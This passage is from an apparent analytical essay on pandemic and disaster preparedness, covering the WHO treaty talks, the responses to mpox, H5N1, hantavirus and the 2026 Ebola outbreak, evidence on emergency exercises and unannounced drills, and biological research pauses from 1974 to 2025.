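Governments also negotiated a treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement. A World Health Assembly committee approved it in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full assembly adopted it the next day, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. It is still not in force. Countries left the hardest part to an annex, under which they would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous viruses in return for access to the vaccines and drugs that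 companies develop from them. Poorer countries gave data in 2020 and then waited for vaccine, so they have good reason to settle the exchange in advance.

Negotiators of the WHO pandemic treaty missed their deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. In November they repeated their promise to finish by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Once they agree, 60 countries must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, as the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark pointed out in Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026). The main legal response to COVID-19 may therefore still need signatures seven years after the virus appeared.

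DevelopmentAid's *World better prepared for pandemics but gains remain fragile* lists two smaller measures: the stronger International Health Regulations, in force since September 2025, and the Pandemic Fund, which pays for preparedness. But the United States has rejected the amended regulations, and it left WHO in January 2026.

### New limits on emergency powers

The backlash against pandemic restrictions led at least 30 states to pass laws limiting public health powers between 2020 and March 2023, according to The Washington Post. Ohio's legislature can now cancel health orders. Pennsylvania voters amended the state constitution in May 2021 so that a governor's emergency declaration expires after 21 days unless lawmakers extend it. In 2025, Idaho barred most businesses and schools from requiring vaccination or other medical treatment.

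These laws differ in how much harm they could do. A governor in Pennsylvania can still act at once, and a vote after three weeks might make people more willing to accept the measures that follow. Idaho's law rules out a measure for any disease until legislators meet and change it. South Korea's lawmakers, by contrast, corrected their contact-tracing law without ending the practice.

### Trust, and willingness to do it again

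Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed more than 440,000 American adults and found that the share with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. The Pew Research Center found a smaller fall in confidence in scientists. The share of adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in them fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, then rose to 76% a year later. Starting from April 2020 makes both declines look larger, because trust tends to rise at the start of a crisis.

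Americans view the measures more favourably than the laws suggest. In a poll by the Harvard school of public health and the de Beaumont Foundation, published in March 2025, 70% said that requiring masks in shops had generally been a good idea, and 56% said the same of closing schools. But approving of past measures takes no effort, and behaviour is less encouraging. The share of American kindergarten children vaccinated against measles fell from about 95% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25, and in 2025 the country had more than 2,000 measles cases, the most in over thirty years.

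Public opinion is a poor guide to whether the country is prepared. In June 2026 the health research organisation KFF (2026) asked 1,321 adults to compare the government's readiness for a pandemic with its readiness in 2020. Forty per cent said it was less prepared and 34% said more. Since January 2025 the share of Democrats answering "less prepared" had risen by 40 percentage points, to 67%, while the share of Republicans answering "more prepared" had risen from 44% to 56%. Both groups were judging the same stockpiles and agencies, so most of the difference must come from how they feel about the president.

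### Mpox and bird flu

Mpox, a relative of smallpox that causes painful sores, began spreading in the United States in May 2022, mainly among men who have sex with men. The government did not need to develop a vaccine at the pace of Operation Warp Speed because it already had one from preparing for a smallpox attack, but most of the doses were in Denmark. Commercial laboratories began testing about seven weeks after the first case and raised weekly capacity from 6,000 tests to 80,000. Testing probably expanded faster than it would have in 2019, because the CDC had learned in 2020 not to try to do everything itself, but South Korea had expanded COVID-19 testing much more quickly.

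Experience with COVID-19 seems to have done little to speed up vaccine delivery to poor countries. According to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, mpox vaccine reached affected low-income countries almost two years after the outbreak began, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccine.

In March 2024 officials confirmed H5N1 bird flu in American dairy cows, probably several months after it had infected them. Laboratories used methods and equipment from the pandemic to look for the virus in sewage and milk, and soon found traces in about a fifth of milk samples from shops. Acting on the results took longer. Many farmers did not want their herds or workers tested, and the government did not begin a national programme of milk testing until December. By early 2025 about 70 people had caught the virus and one had died. It did not spread between people, so the outbreak did not show whether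 the country could have stopped such spread.

The farmers' reluctance had more to do with their income than with COVID-19, but the pandemic did contribute to the cancellation of the vaccine contracts. COVID-19 made mRNA the obvious technology for a bird flu vaccine, but it also made mRNA controversial enough for a health secretary to abandon it during a bird flu outbreak.

### Hantavirus on a cruise ship

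In the spring of 2026, Andes virus, a hantavirus that can occasionally pass between people, infected passengers on a ship in the Atlantic. By 8 May there were eight known cases and three deaths, according to a CDC (2026) advisory. Experts told WRTV (*CDC sidelines itself as hantavirus cruise ship outbreak grabs global attention*, 2026) that the CDC had been absent from the response. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that six Americans who had left the ship learned of their possible exposure from state officials and the news, and that the CDC set up a response team almost a month after the first death.

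Judging the response by that month is harsh, because WHO heard of the cluster only on 2 May. *The Public Health Response to Hantavirus*, from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), describes federal, state and local agencies working together well once they had started. By 21 June every exposed American had completed 42 days of monitoring, and the CDC found no cases in the country. Because the virus spreads so poorly, a slower response would probably have had the same result.

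### Ebola in Congo

The hardest test since COVID-19 is the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which laboratories confirmed in May 2026 and which is still going on. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) compares it with the two largest earlier outbreaks.

| | West Africa, 2014 | Congo, 2018 | Congo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From confirmed cases to WHO's declaration of an international emergency | about 140 days | over 11 months | 2 days |
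| From confirmed cases to opening of the CDC's emergency centre | 110 days | about 10 months | 2 days |
| Early American funding | $21 million in about 6 months | $98 million in 11 months | $375 million pledged in 5 weeks |
| Vaccine | first trials after about 11 months | already available | first trials after about 2 months |

Experience surely explains part of this apparent success, but the table starts counting at laboratory confirmation of the disease, which may have come late. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Ebola Outbreak Is a Test of International Health Cooperation* cites a New York Times report that closing USAID probably delayed detection. Aid groups had already laid off staff trained in rapid response and safe burial. Officials also had more reason to hurry because the outbreak grew extremely fast. It had about 3,200 reported cases by late July, nearly as many as the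 2018 outbreak had in 22 months.

The speed did not contain the outbreak. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 5,794 confirmed cases by 26 August. By 2 December, WHO had counted 12,550 confirmed cases, 6,209 of them fatal, which made this the second-largest Ebola outbreak after the West African epidemic.

One reason is that the world had prepared for a different species of the virus. The 2018 outbreak also took place amid armed conflict, but health workers were able to vaccinate more than 236,000 people against the Zaire species. The 2026 outbreak is of the Bundibugyo species, for which there was no approved vaccine. The trials that began in July tested whether existing products would protect against it. Under the 100 Days Mission, a vaccine would have been due by 23 August. On 4 November, day 173, WHO's experts were recommending that the first vaccines designed for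 Bundibugyo be tested. BioSpace's *RFK Jr. Axes 22 mRNA Vaccine Projects Under BARDA* reports that the mRNA contracts the American government cut or restructured in 2025 included one worth $13.5 million for a vaccine against filoviruses, the family to which Ebola belongs. Nobody can tell whether that vaccine would have worked against Bundibugyo or been ready in time. In 2026 the government committed $50 million to an international fund for Bundibugyo vaccines.

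Some American capacity to treat Ebola survived but went unused. When the American doctor Patrick LaRochelle was exposed to the virus in May, he expected to fly home, as he had in 2018. *How Trump's America First policy hit the Ebola response in Congo* (2026) reports that at least three of the 13 high-security treatment centres in the United States had agreed to take him and an infected colleague. But officials said they did not want to bring infected Americans back, and by late July two had gone to Germany instead. The US government also barred travellers, including its own citizens, who had recently been in Congo. It had not done so in the earlier outbreaks, though many governments closed their borders in 2020. In June travel bans and fighting were disrupting supplies, and Congolese health workers lacked tests and protective gear (Maxmen, 2026, *‘We Live With Fear’*).

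### Whether a deadlier virus would bring more compliance

Some people reply to the evidence on trust that COVID-19 killed well under 1% of those it infected, and that Americans would soon cooperate if a disease killed many more. Some evidence supports this. In 2020, people stayed at home before anyone ordered them to. Older Americans, who faced the greatest danger, were the most likely to get vaccinated. In a CDC survey in August 2022, about half of the men who have sex with men said they had reduced their number of partners because of mpox, though no law required it.

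Ebola is the best available test of whether deadliness is enough to make people cooperate, since about half of confirmed patients in the current outbreak have died. Health workers try to see every contact of a patient regularly so that they can isolate anyone who falls ill. Their target is 95%, but in the eight weeks to early December they reached between 79% and 84%. WHO blames insecurity, poor transport, weak phone networks, displacement and fear, so the missed contacts can't all be counted as refusals. But fear can make people hide from health workers as well as obey them. InterAction's *DRC Ebola Policy Paper July 2026* (2026) credits aid groups that local people already know with reducing refusals. InterAction represents such groups and has an interest in saying so, but there would be few refusals to reduce if deadliness were enough to make people cooperate.

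People also have to believe in the danger before they see it. Most Bangladeshis who heard the cyclone warning in 1991 did not believe it. People have longer to change their minds about a virus than about a storm surge, but the first weeks matter most for containing it, and in those weeks the public has only what officials say to judge how bad it is. Even people who believe the warnings may keep working if they cannot afford to lose a day's pay.

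The hardest case may be a disease perhaps five times as deadly as COVID-19, rather than fifty times. Hospitals would fill very quickly, but the great majority of infected people would recover, and many Americans would know several survivors and nobody who had died. No recent outbreak in a rich country resembles this, so the claim that people would comply is a guess, and it would be risky to base a plan on it.

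## What studies of many exercises and disasters show

The most written-about storms and epidemics may not be typical, so researchers have also pooled results from many exercises and events. In *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters*, Pek, Quah and colleagues (2023) searched two decades of journals and found 20 studies of full-scale exercises that met their criteria. Only one covered how participants did in a later real emergency, a school shooting in Colorado six months after the exercise. There is plenty of evidence that participants think exercises help, but much less evidence that exercises improve the response to a real emergency.

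### Confidence and measured performance

Pek and colleagues sorted the studies using Donald Kirkpatrick's scale for evaluating training. The lowest level is reaction, or whether participants found the training useful. The next levels are learning, behaviour on the job, and results, such as how many patients survive. Seven of the 20 studies measured reactions and 15 measured learning, often by checking whether people followed the plan during the exercise. Only the Colorado study reached the top two levels, but it covered a single incident, so it is hard to say what would have happened without the exercise.

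Other reviews have the same gap. In *Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning*, Waring, Moisi and colleagues (2024) assessed 31 studies published since 2000. The studies reported that participants understood their roles and plans better, communicated better, and felt more confident and less stressed. Waring and colleagues attribute these benefits to realistic scenarios, enough time to correct mistakes, preparation, and a debriefing that returns to the aims of the exercise. Yet 11 of the 20 studies in Pek's review did not mention a debriefing. A systematic review of 29 articles, also from 2023, concluded that exercises reveal weaknesses in plans but found no evidence of a lasting effect on preparedness.

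Confidence can rise much more than knowledge. In *What a disaster* (2006), a study of a hospital exercise combined with teaching, 54% of the staff surveyed said the exercise had benefited them and 63% said it had benefited their department. Their scores on a knowledge test improved significantly from a poor level, but the researchers still considered them inadequate.

An exercise can also help by leading an organisation to fix something, even if the participants forget what they learned. *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) reviewed 22 published simulations, none of them a randomised trial. Thirteen (59%) reported actions that the organisers had taken or intended to take, such as colour-coding clothes to show who had which role. The true share of exercises that lead to a fix could be lower, because the figure includes actions that were only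 intended and because keen hospitals are probably more likely to publish. It could also be higher, since a hospital may fix a fault after the article appears. Ledbury and colleagues suspect that organisers put so much work into the exercise that they treat it as the end of the process.

Biddinger, Savoia and colleagues (2010), in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, found that unclear leadership, poor communication with the public and weak plans for a surge of patients came up repeatedly, much as they did in the British exercises before Cygnus. If organisations usually fixed the faults they found, those faults should become rarer.

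Some evidence suggests that practice improves measured performance, at least in other exercises. In *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013) scored hospitals in one American state on a tabletop exercise about hazardous materials. Hospitals that had done at least three exercises in the past three years performed significantly better than the rest. Hospital size, teaching status and the amount of classroom training staff had received made no significant difference. These scores are better evidence than a survey of opinions, but hospitals that were already well run may have held more exercises, and getting better at tabletop exercises does not necessarily make a hospital better at handling emergencies.

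### Exercises that a real emergency followed

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment. By chance, health staff in the region had held two exercises two months earlier. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop discussion, mostly among commanders. Exercise Socrates ran in real time and simulated 187 casualties from a bomb and gunmen at Manchester airport. Both used a new plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take.

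Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers, 79 of whom had responded to the Arena bombing. The 36 who had been in an exercise felt better trained than the 50 who had not, with average ratings of 3.61 and 3.06, a statistically significant difference. The groups did not differ significantly on the other 17 measures, including how well they thought they had responded and how clear their roles had been.

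The results consist of what staff thought months later, so the researchers overstated them by calling them "strong objective evidence" that exercises had improved the response. But the survey could have missed a real benefit. People who had not taken part in the exercises worked beside colleagues who had and followed the same plan, so the exercises may have helped both groups.

The interviews are more convincing than the ratings, because some interviewees traced particular decisions to Socrates. The new distribution plan was still unfinished in May, and one interviewee said nobody would have used it that night without the confidence gained from the exercise. Hospitals already knew how many patients to expect, so ambulance controllers did not have to ring round asking for space. Another responder kept room in the operating theatres for head injuries and was sure they would not have known to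 do so before the exercise. When asked directly, 24 of the 28 people who had been in Socrates said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 who had been in Elsa.

Two months is a short gap, though, and one participant did not know whether the training would have come back so readily after six. An earlier police exercise had done less good. The public inquiry into the bombing, under John Saunders, found in 2022 that fire crews took more than two hours to reach the Arena, partly because they could not get through to the police officer coordinating the first response, who had far too much to do. The police exercise, held a year before the bombing, had exposed the same weakness, but the force had not dealt with it.

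After the March 2011 tsunami in Japan, Nakamura, Yi and colleagues surveyed adults in the town of Shichigahama whose homes had been seriously damaged (*Effect of tsunami drill experience on evacuation behavior*, 2018). Of the 2,314 who were in town when the earthquake struck, 67% evacuated. After adjustment for other differences, people who had taken part in a tsunami drill had about twice the odds of evacuating (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.53 to 2.61). Odds are the number who left divided by the number who stayed, so doubling the odds less than doubles the number who leave. For example, if 60% of those without practice had left, doubling the odds would raise the figure to 75%.

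That would still be a large effect, but people who attend drills are probably more cautious to begin with, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that researchers have measured. The survey also reached only survivors. If people without practice were more likely to stay and drown, the survey would understate the benefit of practice.

Another investigation of the 2011 tsunami, however, found that drills had no effect on whether people left in time. *People's Response to Potential Natural Hazard-Triggered Technological Threats after a Sudden-Onset Earthquake*, a survey in Indonesia, found that about a third of respondents had taken part in a drill or similar activity, but they were no more likely than others to evacuate immediately after an earthquake. Those who gathered at the evacuation point did know more about local preparedness groups. Drills may well help in some places,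 but the evidence is too mixed to say how much they help in general.

### What organisations learn from failures and near misses

Space launches are useful for studying how organisations learn from real events, because they are repeated often and it is usually obvious whether they worked. In *Failing to learn*, Madsen and Desai (2010) analysed orbital launches worldwide from 1957 to 2004 and found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. The size of a failure and the organisation's earlier experience also affected how much it learned.

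A likely reason is that a failure forces people to investigate. In October 2002, foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Atlantis and hit a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and NASA kept flying. When foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia the following January, the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return and killed all seven astronauts. NASA then grounded the remaining shuttles for more than two years.

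Morgan reports in *Learning From Failed Attempts* that Madsen recommends learning from smaller, less damaging mistakes rather than seeking out failures. Unfortunately, people tend to misjudge these mistakes. Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss. They rated the manager about the same for the near miss as for the success, and much lower for the failure. In further experiments, people who had read about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often than people who had not. The same probability of failure felt less dangerous to them, though they did not necessarily calculate a lower one.

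Airlines do better, at least with familiar dangers. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied airline data from 1990 to 2007. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), they found that airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category that had already caused accidents. Otherwise, airlines tended not to learn from it. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about a new danger before it does serious harm, because a new danger has no record of accidents.

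Most disaster agencies have far fewer events to learn from than an airline. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), a theoretical paper, James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggested that an organisation can learn more from a single event by recording many aspects of it and letting people with different aims interpret it. It can also study events that nearly happened, or invent plausible histories and work through them, roughly as exercise designers do. But a detailed story can be persuasive even when it is wrong. When two aircraft narrowly avoid a collision, for example, one person can see proof that the system is unsafe and another proof that it works. People in an organisation may agree on either interpretation and still be wrong.

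### False alarms and the politics of preparation

A false alarm resembles a near miss, but people usually learn from it about the warning rather than the hazard. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared US tornado casualties with the share of earlier warnings in the same area that had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) asked coastal residents in the Carolinas about two hurricanes in 1996 and found that false alarms had little influence on whether they would evacuate again.

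Both results could be right. A family has days to think about a hurricane, can watch it approach on television and may understand why the forecast changed. With a tornado siren, the family has minutes to respond and may never learn whether there was a tornado nearby. Nobody has shown that these differences explain the results. If they do, officials may be able to repeat a precaution safely when people can see why it was reasonable.

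Voters also affect what governments do between disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief, but not for spending on preparedness. The researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. The ratio depends on which projects and disasters they counted, but even a much lower one would make preparedness a better use of money than most relief. Politicians seeking re-election have little reason to fund preparedness, except perhaps just after a disaster, while it is still on voters' minds. This would help explain why Ontario filled its stockpile after SARS and then let it expire.

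### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Scoring countries' readiness is cheaper than running exercises. The Global Health Security Index rated 195 countries in 2019, using public information on areas such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency plans. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both then fared badly in the COVID-19 pandemic. WHO's Joint External Evaluation bases its scores on visits by outside experts. Najmul Haider and colleagues reported in 2020 that neither score was correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died.

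Early comparisons like this are unreliable because poor countries tend to have low scores, young populations and incomplete records of deaths. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues tried to correct for these problems in a study of 177 countries up to September 2021, published in The Lancet in 2022. They estimated infections instead of relying on reported cases, and adjusted fatality rates for age. Preparedness scores still had no meaningful association with infections or fatality rates, but higher trust was associated with fewer infections. The team calculated that, if this link was causal, raising trust in government everywhere to Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by 13%, and raising trust between people to Denmark's level would have reduced them by 40%.

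Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the index in 2023. They compared countries' excess mortality, also allowing for age, and found that it was lower in those with higher scores. Several of them had worked on the index, so they had an interest in the result, but excess mortality is a sensible measure because it does not depend on a country's testing. The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A country might have as many infections as its neighbours but fewer deaths overall if its hospitals kept working.

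The index's defenders also argue that it measures what a country can do, and that a government may choose not to do it. That seems fair for the United States. But measuring only capacity limits the index's value as a forecast, since the public wants to know what will happen and not just what could. The argument is also hard to disprove, because defenders can always blame a bad result on the government of the day. These arguments give little reason to abandon the view of Jang and colleagues that the index is a better guide to general capacity than to how similar countries will compare.

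### How much a pass is worth

Exercises test actions rather than documents, but passing one may still be weak evidence that a hospital is ready for a disaster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ready hospitals pass a certain exercise 90% of the time and unready ones pass it 60% of the time. An official thinks a given hospital is equally likely to be ready or unready. Among 200 such hospitals, 90 of the 100 ready ones would pass, and so would 60 of the 100 unready ones. Ready hospitals would account for 90 of the 150 passes, so a pass should raise the official's estimate of the chance that a hospital is ready only from 50% to 60%.

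A fail would be more informative. Only 10 of the 50 hospitals that failed would be ready, so the official's belief that the hospital is ready should fall to 20%. The table compares this invented exercise with two other invented ones, one easier and one harder.

| Exercise | Ready hospitals that pass | Unready hospitals that pass | Belief in readiness after a pass | Belief in readiness after a fail |
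|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 99% | 95% | 51% | 17% |
| As in the example | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Harder | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |

Many ready hospitals fail the harder exercise, but passing it is much stronger evidence of readiness because few unready hospitals pass. Three passes in a row on the middle exercise would also help, raising the official's belief that a hospital is ready to about 77%, provided that an unready hospital had an independent 40% chance of failing each time. The chances would not be independent if the organisers reused the scenario and the staff remembered the answers.

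In practice, nobody knows these pass rates, because measuring them would require a real emergency at many hospitals that had already done the exercise. But a very high overall pass rate is a warning sign. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) describes 50 drills at New York health centres in which actors pretended to have influenza or measles. Staff passed the screening step in 49 of them by offering a mask or alerting the medical team. The centres may have been that good at screening, but with only one failure the drill could hardly distinguish between them.

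### Drills without notice and assessors from outside

An unready hospital can prepare for an announced exercise by calling in its best staff and reading the plan, but it can't do this for a surprise drill. Between December 2015 and May 2016, actors posing as patients with a fever walked into 49 New York emergency departments and described either a rash after a trip to Europe or a cough after a trip to the Middle East. Staff passed if they gave the patient a mask and put them in isolation. Foote, Styles and Quinn (2017) report in *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* that staff passed 74 of 95 drills (78%) and that 19 of the hospitals failed at least once. Staff passed 88% of the time when somebody had asked about travel and 21% when nobody had, so the drills also suggest that hospitals could improve by asking about travel more consistently.

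*Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder scenario from the first half of 2026, in which actors played patients with bird flu. The patients had a cough, a fever and an inflamed eye, but had not travelled. If asked about contact with sick people, the actors replied, "Does a sick bird count?" and said they had tried to rescue a duck in Central Park. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 44 of 73 drills, or 60%. They asked about travel in 80% of drills, but on arrival they asked about sick or dead animals in only 10%. Only a quarter of the clinicians who saw the patient wore all the recommended protective equipment.

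The fall from 78% to 60% does not prove that hospitals got worse, since the later drills included outpatient clinics and urgent care centres, and some were outside New York City. But emergency departments alone passed only 55% of the time. They gave out masks almost as often as in 2016 but isolated far fewer patients. Perhaps staff had learned to look for diseases that travellers bring home, and this did not prepare them well for a disease that patients could catch locally. Repeating the 2016 scenario would not have revealed this.

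Even these drills were probably a little too easy, because the organisations had volunteered, their coordinators had received a page of information about bird flu beforehand, and some staff may have guessed what was happening.

Surprise is harder to arrange for a disaster with many casualties, because a hospital has real patients to look after. Waxman, Chan and colleagues (2017) developed a 75-minute exercise, described in *Assessing and Improving Hospital Mass-Casualty Preparedness*. The hospital agrees to a week, and one trusted member of staff knows the exact time. Four outside assessors then arrive and announce that a bomb has gone off nearby. Every 15 minutes they hand over a list of imaginary casualties, while the staff try to find beds elsewhere in the hospital for the patients already in the emergency department.

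The main measure is the number of treatment spaces in the department minus the number of patients who need one. If a department has 40 spaces and 36 such patients, and 15 serious casualties arrive, it is 11 spaces short. If the staff then find 12 beds elsewhere, it has one to spare. A bed counts only if the staff name a location precise enough for a porter to take a patient there, so they can't just promise to find room, as FEMA could promise equipment in Hurricane Pam. Ledbury and colleagues give a smaller example of this problem, in which people who only pretend to fetch the key to a cupboard may not discover that they don't know where it is.

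The method makes its own unrealistic assumptions, for example that patients leave the emergency department as soon as somebody finds them a bed. But exercises may not need to be realistic in every detail. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 studies and found that exercises with whiteboards and cut-out patients produced much the same kinds of learning as live ones. Only six of the studies used the cheaper format, and few of the 36 measured performance, so this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. Still, Exercise Socrates, which used whiteboards and cut-outs, is one of the few exercises with any evidence that it helped in a real disaster.

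Organisers also have to decide whether to teach people or test them. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) found that most exercises had more than one main aim, and they recommend choosing just one because aims can conflict. For example, a facilitator who helps a struggling team teaches it more but makes the exercise a less accurate test of what the team can do alone. Tests also need consistent scoring so that organisers can compare results across organisations and years.

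Hospitals may not welcome such comparisons. To persuade them to try out the 75-minute exercise, RAND, which employed Waxman and colleagues, agreed not to keep records of how each one performed. It probably had to, because few hospitals would volunteer for a surprise test that might embarrass them. But if one of those hospitals later faces a real bombing, RAND will be unable to check whether the exercise predicted how well it coped.

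## Pauses in biological research since 1974

Anyone who wants to know whether one pause in research makes the next one easier has to look at real pauses, because hardly anybody practises stopping a line of research. Biologists have paused more often than other scientists. Since 1974, researchers or the American government have halted work four times because a dangerous organism might escape from a laboratory.

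| Pause | Who called it | What stopped | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 11 American scientists | Two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment | 7 months | A conference that proposed safety rules instead |
| 2012 | 39 influenza researchers | Making H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals | 12 months (60 days planned) | The researchers, once some governments had set rules |
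| 2014 | The White House | Federal funding for making influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous | 38 months | A new federal review |
| 2025 | President Trump | Federal funding for "dangerous" changes to any pathogen | 19 months so far | Nothing yet |

### The moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different species and copy this recombinant DNA in bacteria. They mostly used a species that lives in the human gut, and some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and infect people. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 raised the problem with the National Academy of Sciences, which asked the biochemist Paul Berg for help. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, while most other work could continue. The first would give bacteria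 new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would put DNA from animal viruses into them.

Nobody inspected laboratories, and the signatories could not punish anyone. Leading participants later said they knew of no breach. This is believable, because few laboratories could do the work and their staff knew one another, but they might not have heard of a breach. In 1977, when official rules were in force, researchers in San Francisco racing to copy the insulin gene used bacterial material that the government had not yet certified. Outsiders learned of it months later from the journal Science.

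In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to continue the moratorium. They proposed that research go ahead with safeguards matched to the risk of each experiment, according to a timeline from the National Academies. Low-risk work would need little more than ordinary care, while riskier work would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Scientists would still put off the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned these proposals into guidelines for its grant-holders in June 1976.

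The danger turned out to be much smaller than Berg's group had feared, and NIH relaxed the guidelines several times from 1978 onwards. The moratorium therefore probably prevented no disaster. Its value as practice for later hazards depends on the national committee, the rules, and the safety committee at each institution that it left behind.

### Asilomar as a model and as a warning

Berg thought Asilomar had worked very well. In a 2008 Nature essay, he argued that scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves and letting journalists watch the debate, and that this had allowed the research to continue. People worried about a new technology still call for "another Asilomar".

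Others think it is a poor model. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. In 2015 Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study the politics of science, argued that the organisers had kept the agenda too narrow. The meeting covered laboratory accidents but not biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to regret the moratorium as an overreaction.

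Kennedy was right about who decided. But the pause probably also ended within seven months because the agenda was narrow, and biologists could work out how to keep bacteria inside a laboratory. A conference on whether people should alter human genes might never have reached a conclusion.

The claim about trust looks weaker. In the summer of 1976, within weeks of NIH's guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to stop the riskier recombinant DNA work. A panel of residents, none of them molecular biologists, heard both sides for months, then recommended letting the research proceed under NIH's rules with some extra safeguards. The city made this law in February 1977. Cambridge's decision to seek its own moratorium suggests that Asilomar had not settled the matter for the public, but the residents had a set of rules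 to accept only because Asilomar had produced one.

### The flu researchers' pause of 2012

In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel the American government had set up in 2004, asked journals to leave out the details. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days so that governments could discuss it, but would continue testing viruses found in nature.

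The pause had a clear scope and named signatories, so anyone could see who had promised what. The signatories included the leaders of most of the laboratories able to do the experiments, but again nobody inspected them. The pause also came late, because Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished their experiments, whereas Berg's group had stopped before doing theirs. Fouchier and Kawaoka both published their results by June, after the advisory board reversed its position.

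The pause was planned for 60 days and lasted a year. The researchers ended it in January 2013, but only for countries whose governments had decided how to regulate the work, so those with American funding had to wait a little longer. During the pause, in March 2012, the American government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that somebody could misuse. Officials would review any federally funded project that used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might produce one of seven outcomes, such as making the pathogen easier to spread.

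### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In the summer of 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and other scientists were campaigning for limits on gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In October the White House stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses and asked privately funded researchers to stop too.

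Compliance was easier to check this time, at least for federally funded research, because NIH knew which projects it was paying for. Its director, Francis Collins, later said that the pause had first stopped 21 projects, ten of which NIH had let resume. So the pause had at first covered a good deal of work that officials did not think dangerous enough to stop, including attempts to find animals in which to test treatments for MERS.

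The advisory board that had dealt with the bird flu papers spent much of the pause deciding what should replace it, using a risk assessment of about a thousand pages. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) describes the replacement as an extra layer of review for grants that proposed making viruses more dangerous. The health department sent only three projects through this review in the first few years. Researchers may have stopped proposing such work, or the agencies may have been applying its definition too narrowly. Outsiders could not tell which, because the government did not publish the reviews.

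### The order of May 2025

COVID-19 revived the dispute because some people believe the virus came from a laboratory. The government wrote a broader review policy in 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order pausing "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* notes that the order gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy.

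NIH responded within two days, in its *Implementation Update* (2025). In June it ended funding for projects of this kind in "countries of concern" and countries with weak oversight, and suspended all the others. It also told grant-holders to review their own research, according to a University of Maine summary.

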